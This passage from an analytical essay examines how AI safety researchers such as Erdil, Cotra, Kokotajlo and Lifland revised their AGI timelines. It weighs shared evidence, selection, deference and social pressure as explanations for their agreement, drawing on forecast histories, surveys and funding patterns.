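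Erdil explained part of the change in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a 2025 Epoch AI podcast with his colleague Matthew Barnett. He said he had been too pessimistic about mathematics, but he cared more about having underestimated revenue, which he considered a more objective measure of useful AI. In 2023 he thought a leading AI company might be earning about $30 billion a year in ten years' time. Anthropic had passed that level by May 2026, about seven years early, when it was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year, according to Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

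Erdil still expected a long wait in 2025 because he thought AI had improved far less at carrying out plans, adapting to changes and doing simple tasks than at mathematics. He argued that these abilities are harder to build than mathematical skill. In chess, for example, taking a program from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion took about 100,000 times as much computing, yet human players at those two levels have much the same brains. Evolution evidently did little to improve human chess. It has probably done a great deal to improve skills that nearly everyone has, such as handling objects, and engineers must now match that work. Erdil also pointed out that research depends on hundreds of inputs besides mathematics, so automating mathematics alone wouldn't transform the economy.

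Barnett asked why Erdil didn't "update all the way" if his revisions always went in the same direction. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to show a bias. The table now contains three revisions, all towards earlier dates. If each were equally likely to go either way, that would happen one time in eight, so chance could explain them.

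Erdil also now expects something close to the evidence that he once said would change his mind. In 2023 he was asked to imagine an AI that had trained on other kinds of video game and became decent at its first shooting game within about an hour. He said that seeing this by 2025 would probably move him substantially towards the others' view. In 2025 he was still citing Claude's struggle to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, which took it about 72 hours. But Patel reports that Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop, by next year. This would not necessarily meet the 2023 condition, because a company could train an AI on thousands of games and it might still be slow to learn an unfamiliar kind.

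Erdil's disagreement with Kokotajlo has shrunk mostly because Erdil now expects an earlier date. In 2023, their medians were 36 years apart, and Kokotajlo's was 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats any human expert is now before 2029, so his date has moved by at most about two years, while Erdil's has moved by more than twenty. The milestones differ somewhat, but not enough to explain why Erdil's date moved so much more.

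Erdil has clearly been able to argue for his later date. Epoch AI employed him when he had the longest timelines on its staff, and had him on its podcast to defend them. He has since left to co-found Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents in order to automate work. His long timelines are unlikely to be why he left, because Barnett, whose timelines were among the shortest at Epoch AI, left to co-found the same company.

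### Doubts about agents

Some sceptics argue against confidence in an early date without offering a late one. Cole Wyeth, commenting on the dialogue between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, thought a 60 per cent chance by 2030 was too high because language models were so bad at pursuing goals. Wyeth wrote that Claude ran a vending machine business worse than a high school student would. Wyeth promised to change position if AI could do realistic software tasks that take people more than 8 to 16 hours. Wyeth had offered to bet the AI 2027 team money on this, but they hadn't accepted.

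According to METR's latest figures, public models have passed that threshold, with horizons of up to 27 hours. Wyeth could object that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Wiblin says that METR times people who have never seen the code, and that someone who works on it every day might need only a tenth as long in some cases, which would reduce 27 hours to 2.7. But if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, even the reduced figure will pass 8 hours in about May 2027 and 16 hours by the end of August.

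Wiblin's account of the past year also counts against sceptics who name a particular obstacle. In October 2025, the prevailing view in the industry was that AI couldn't do important jobs until it became far more reliable, could keep learning after training, or improved in some other major way. Two months later, programmers began handing whole projects to AI agents. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles, and companies had just trained larger models for longer. But in July 2026 AI still struggled to run a business, and Wiblin thought the difference between tidy and messy work was one of the biggest open questions about AGI.

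The argument that AI is too unreliable for people to use widely has influenced at least one prominent forecaster. In an early 2025 comment on the 2023 dialogue, Cotra said she had previously been more dismissive of sceptics who made this argument, but now found that it matched her experience, since AI agents were still useless to her. She expected a later date than Kokotajlo, and told him that her timelines would have been as short as his if useful personal assistants had arrived along with faster progress on benchmarks.

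Cotra's timelines still shortened overall because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take people a few hours. She described them as close to Ryan Greenblatt's, which were roughly the geometric mean of her 2023 forecast of 13 years and Kokotajlo's of 4 years, or about 7 years.

### Why so few long timelines remain

These cases mostly support the view that people with later dates have shortened their timelines. Erdil's estimate fell from more than twenty years to less than twenty, and Cotra's fell by roughly half. Cotra said in 2023 that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano might have slightly longer timelines than she did. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and was calling for a pause. Patel, whose interviews had spread the sceptical case a year earlier,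 now expected superintelligence by 2030. Only Erdil had held long timelines, but all four people shortened theirs.

People's reasons for revising their forecasts are mostly public and can be checked. Erdil cited revenue and Cotra cited benchmarks, and both had underestimated progress. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated it even more, while the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Social pressure may have contributed to the revisions, but people had good reasons to make them without it.

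Benson-Tilsen is the exception because, at least up to 2025, he had not moved towards earlier dates. Spread evenly, his 2023 figures imply a chance of roughly 1 to 5 per cent for the five and a half years to the end of 2030, and his later estimate was 0.5 to 1 per cent. He is also the best candidate for someone whom colleagues answer at length but don't fund. The only evidence for this is his complaint about slow projects and one unanswered inquiry to Coefficient Giving. Testing it properly would require a list of applications and refusals, including those from projects with quick results, because funders also turn down many of those.

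The hardest thing to learn from the public record is how many people left the field or never joined it. Someone who shortens their timelines often writes a post about it, and someone who keeps a late date may debate it, but a graduate student who expects AGI in 2080 and chooses to work on malaria usually leaves no public record of that decision. Published cases therefore overrepresent people who changed their minds relative to people who stayed away. Benson-Tilsen's partial withdrawal is publicly known only because he mentioned it in a comment.

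Little in these cases suggests that expecting late AGI keeps anyone from speaking. According to Wiblin, sceptical interviews shaped the conversation inside the industry in autumn 2025. But many of the doubters with the largest audiences expected AI sooner than Benson-Tilsen does. For example, the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought it would take about a decade to make agents work. The field has been more willing to debate whether transformative AI is three or fifteen years away than to plan for the chance that it is fifty years away.

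## How safety researchers come to their timelines

Erdil and Cotra publicly explained why they moved to earlier dates, but most safety researchers have never explained how they chose theirs. Their timelines could be similar for four reasons. They may have seen the same evidence. People who already expected AI soon may have been more likely to join the field. Researchers may defer to a few trusted forecasters. And some may give an early date to avoid losing standing, a job or a grant. All four explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

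| Explanation | What we should see if it matters a great deal |
|---|---|
| Shared evidence | People revise in both directions after public events, and outsiders who see the same events move the same way |
| Selection | Newcomers already expect AI soon when they arrive, and their dates change little afterwards |
| Deference | Dates cluster around those of a few well-known forecasters and change after conversations, and people struggle to defend them |
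| Social or career pressure | People say one thing in public and another in private, and those who give an unwelcome date lose something by it |

A commenter on METR's time-horizon data said that how people should update on it depends on their existing forecast. Someone who gave AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2027 should lower that figure a little, someone at 20 to 25 per cent should keep it, and someone at 10 per cent or less should raise it. Evidence like this brings forecasts closer together even when people update independently. Deference has the same effect, so to distinguish the two we need to know who changed their forecast, when, and whether they can defend the new date to someone who disagrees.

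Agreement can be worth less than it seems under either explanation. Suppose the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ with one another. Averaging their forecasts is then as informative as averaging those of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

forecasters whose errors are independent. For the 59 leaders polled before the Summit on Existential Security, a correlation of 0.1 would leave about nine independent opinions, and a correlation of 0.5 would leave about two. Nobody has measured ρ. It would probably be above zero even if all 59 had worked alone, because they would have studied the same benchmarks.

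### Testimony about deference

The only direct measurement of whom people defer to on AI timelines dates from October 2022, when 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the three people they deferred to most, in order. They could also name themselves, meaning that they relied on their own thinking. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports that "myself" and Ajeya Cotra each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next. The paper groups Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depend on similar assumptions, so someone who defers to all three is not relying on three independent opinions.

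Anyone could answer the survey, and people may have preferred to say that they thought for themselves. One reader suggested saying that the results show whom respondents claim to defer to. A respondent thought they might have claimed an independent view when they were really confused and had picked up beliefs from the people around them. Respondents therefore probably deferred more than their answers imply. But Cotra's median in 2022 was still about 2040, so someone who copied it would have had a timeline of just under twenty years, which is not very short.

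Demski's timelines grew longer after talks with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and shorter after talks with Kokotajlo, which shows how much individual people can sway a forecast. Changing one's mind because of good arguments is not deference. But an argument should remain as convincing after the conversation ends, so these swings suggest that Demski was doing more than weighing reasons.

Demski's median also shortened on average over those years, and Demski gave two reasons that don't depend on who was talking. The release of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in September 2024 suggested that leading companies could change their methods when the old ones stopped producing gains. *AI 2027* then persuaded Demski that AI could set off an intelligence explosion without improving steadily at everything. It could improve at the skills that matter for AI research, and its other abilities could catch up later.

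In a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt said he usually states probabilities closer to what he would believe if he set other people's opinions aside. This guards against double counting. Suppose one forecaster's research points to AGI in 2040, another's equally good research points to 2060, and eight people adopt the first date. A newcomer who averages all ten dates gets 2042, although the evidence supports 2050. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* proposes a simpler remedy, that people say openly when they are repeating Cotra's date or have no view of their own.

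Greenblatt says he can't fully separate his own view from other people's, because he formed it by talking to many of them. Taking their opinions into account slightly widens his forecast and moves its median later, though it also raises his probability for very early dates. If other researchers adjust their views in the same way but publish the unadjusted forecasts, some published timelines are a little shorter than the ones the researchers actually hold.

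Kokotajlo's date is also later because he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time of AI's coding speed-up. He uses five months, but with the three and a half months implied by Anthropic's corrected surveys, the simple formula would put the Automated Coder about six months earlier. Before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo argued that information cascades were making the community's timelines too long. When he polled readers of one of his posts, the dates they had reached by their own reasoning were earlier than their overall views, a result he called weak evidence.

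These examples come from people whose dates were already earlier than most, so listening to others was likely to move their dates later. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 will be influenced towards an earlier date. Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and thinks this was at least partly due to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Whether deference shortens a person's timeline depends on where they start and whom they trust. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026) points out that "defer to the experts" doesn't specify whether the experts are superforecasters, company heads or machine learning professors, and that choosing among them already takes judgement.

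People can also take their dates from how others act. In *Dangers of deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2022) warns that people infer beliefs from someone's behaviour and adopt them, even though that person may not hold them. The arguments about leverage make this mistake easy. Under Delaney's rule, for example, Ord would plan for a date about five years before his median, and a newcomer could mistake that date for his forecast. The same mistake could explain why the alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey wrongly thought their colleagues expected AGI within five years.

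In a LessWrong discussion, Benson-Tilsen wrote that many people with short timelines adopted their dates first and the good arguments for them afterwards. He said he could tell because they can repeat the arguments but can't discuss the examples or open questions behind them. Another participant replied that it is normal for other people's arguments to change someone's mind, and that most people do check whether the ideas seem true. A third said that people form most beliefs this way when they can't easily verify them. Benson-Tilsen answered that few such beliefs guide so many important decisions, and that a consensus is less likely to be right in so uncertain a field. He also argues that people who copy a conclusion don't learn the details behind it, so they can't revise it properly when new evidence arrives.

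In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen considered why people had given him varied reasons for expecting AGI soon. Many separate reasons might support the conclusion, or they might all rest on one point he had missed. He might have been talking to an unrepresentative group, and he said he had been. Or people might have some other motive for holding the view and invent reasons afterward. He also worried that people no longer distinguish "AGI will come soon" from "we are willing to work together to prevent a catastrophe". If so, a colleague who predicts AGI in 2075 may sound uncommitted, and people could avoid giving late dates without anyone threatening them.

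Most of this criticism comes from one person, so it should not count as several independent reports. Benson-Tilsen also has a stake, since he promotes slow projects that short timelines make less attractive. The testimony on both sides shows that deference happens, but not how often. Only a handful of people have described how they reached their dates, and they are probably more reflective or more critical than most. People are also poor judges of what changed their minds.

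### A small and close-knit field

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which opinions could spread easily. Most organisations rely on donors with strong ties to effective altruism. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, and is also Transformer's main funder. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors, depend on a few similar donors. Funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and many are friends, housemates or partners.

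Safety researchers hold much of their discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, even people who work on alignment professionally must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. One is that they already work with everyone they want to talk to.

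People in the field defend these arrangements because they save time. Alex Altair, who recently recruited a research team, told Transformer that vetting a stranger takes much more work than hiring someone he knows. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Transformer also reports that people mostly seem to handle conflicts of interest in good faith, and that marriages between colleagues also occur in academia.

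Short timelines may encourage this isolation. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. If researchers skip outside review for that reason, fewer outsiders will challenge their timelines.

Transformer's article shows that the field has the conditions for groupthink, but it offers no data on timelines. In the Summit survey, leaders from this network mostly gave similar dates for AGI but disagreed widely about the risk of catastrophe. This suggests that close ties alone don't explain the similar dates, since such ties should have produced agreement about risk as well. Forecasters can use public trends in benchmarks and revenue to estimate dates, but they have no similar data for the chance of catastrophe. This favours shared evidence as an explanation for the agreement on dates,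 though people may also defer to others more on dates than on risk.

### Forecast histories

The clearest evidence that forecasters revise their timelines in response to new evidence comes from those who have published their past estimates. The AI Futures Project has listed the median dates Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for AGI, with reasons for many of the changes.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
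|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The early figures are rough because the project worked out Kokotajlo's first two medians from the chances he gave for 2040. His November 2020 forecast was also for a "point of no return", not AGI, so part of the twenty-year drop during 2020 may come from a change of milestone. The April 2026 figures are based on the project's statement that both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

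Kokotajlo's first recorded median forecast for AGI was 52 years away and Lifland's was 39, so selection for people who already expected AGI soon can't explain why these two expect it now. They may still be unusual, since a young forecaster whose median stayed at 2070 would be less well known. Selection could also be stronger among people who joined the field recently. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. If 200 people who expect AGI by 2032 join a field of 100 who expect it in 2045, the field's median falls to 2032 or earlier without anyone changing their mind. Testing for this effect would require asking newcomers for their timelines when they arrive and again a few years later.

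In 2021, Lifland tried to correct for selection by discounting the views of people in AI and AI safety, assuming they leaned towards early dates. In July 2022, Lifland moved the median forecast ten years earlier because models had done far better than expected on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier. It had already moved 22 years by the time work on *AI 2027* began in January 2024, so working closely with Kokotajlo on that project can't explain most of the change.

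Both forecasters then moved their estimates later. Kokotajlo went from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, citing an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between passing benchmarks and doing real work. He said he probably found it convincing because events such as the slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. This fits Benson-Tilsen's claim that reasons follow conclusions, but here evidence had shaped the intuitions, and it moved his date later. In August, Kokotajlo reported a median at the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt.

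Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the group's model, and the group's next model moved it to 2035. If social pressure had fixed the answer in advance, Lifland could have adjusted another input to keep the 2031 date.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction and shortened their timelines. The AI Futures Project explained that new models had continued METR's faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

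The group also gave a little weight to repeated predictions by researchers at AI companies that AI would soon automate AI research. It argued that if nobody at the companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the belief of some researchers there that it is possible must count slightly in its favour. The group is open about this deference, so readers can discount it.

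Kokotajlo has also acted on his forecasts. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need some money within three years, because he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50 per cent around then. Someone who gave an early date only to please colleagues would have little reason to plan personal finances around it.

Colleagues who talk constantly can change their timelines together because they influence each other, so outsiders' views are a better test of whether evidence is driving the changes. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that short timelines spread through the AI world after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that opinion shifted back in the second half of 2025. Metaculus forecasters had moved their estimates later by February 2026, then moved them earlier again. According to Wiblin, Andrej Karpathy, a programmer whose standing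 doesn't depend on the safety field, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed that judgement two months later.

Groups further from the field, such as machine learning researchers and LEAP's superforecasters, have also come to expect more progress from AI or to expect it sooner. Social pressure inside the safety field can hardly explain these changes. But LEAP's experts still expect AGI much later than the Summit leaders do. Shared evidence explains why these groups all moved in the same direction better than it explains the remaining gap, so selection and deference may also play a part.

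Fashion can also push opinion in either direction. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* contrasts the noisy swings in mood with AI's usefulness, which grew a bit every month. One way to check whether a single forecaster overreacts is to add up the squares of all the changes in their probability. If they start at probability p and update correctly, the total should be p(1 − p) on average by the time the answer is known.

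In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he had raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 per cent to a little below 30. He calls these guesses unstable. If a forecaster is well calibrated and starts at 15 per cent, the squared changes in their probability should add up to 0.1275 on average (0.15 × 0.85) by the time the question is settled. A 15-point change adds 0.0225 (0.15 × 0.15), so Greenblatt can expect to make about six changes of that size, and one is not a sign of overreaction. If he made fifteen, he would probably be reacting to the prevailing mood.

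### Penalties for an unwelcome date

No safety researcher is publicly known to have lost a job or a grant for stating a long timeline. Critics do complain about the atmosphere. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the people most focused on near-term AGI were insular, intolerant of disagreement and prone to quoting each other ever shorter timelines. That description may be accurate, but it doesn't show that anyone hid a long timeline or suffered for stating one.

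Greenblatt has publicly rejected a forecast much shorter than his own. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. The people he thanked for comments or discussion included Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra, forecasters who disagreed with one another. Greenblatt could contradict a leading AI company, but he had an established reputation and still expected AGI fairly soon. A junior researcher with a median AGI forecast of 2075 might find it harder to speak up.

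Better evidence of past stigma comes from universities, where it was directed at the safety field. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, and research on existential risk from AI more broadly, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Neither described a department punishing anyone for a short timeline, and the academics may have objected more to claims about extinction than to predicted dates. Saphra says AI safety is now very popular among students.

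Before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo thought that the wider public treated shorter timelines as crazier, and that many people who expected AGI within fifteen years kept quiet. Some were also afraid of spreading dangerous information. If he was right, social pressure once made the field's public timelines longer than its private ones. As that pressure eased, people could have stated earlier dates without changing their minds.

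Companies seem to pressure researchers more over what they say about risks than over their timelines. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff faced a much lower bar for publishing claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides. Another former employee said people avoided projects they did not expect the company to let them publish.

People who expect AGI later may be at a greater disadvantage when they seek funding. Benson-Tilsen says he has discussed human intelligence enhancement with more than five people connected to funders in or near the field, and all of them dismissed it because timelines are short. His account is second-hand, and he wants such projects to be funded. Even if it is accurate, the funders were not necessarily punishing anyone for a belief, because a funder who sincerely expects AGI within ten years would give the same answer to a colleague who agreed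 about the date.
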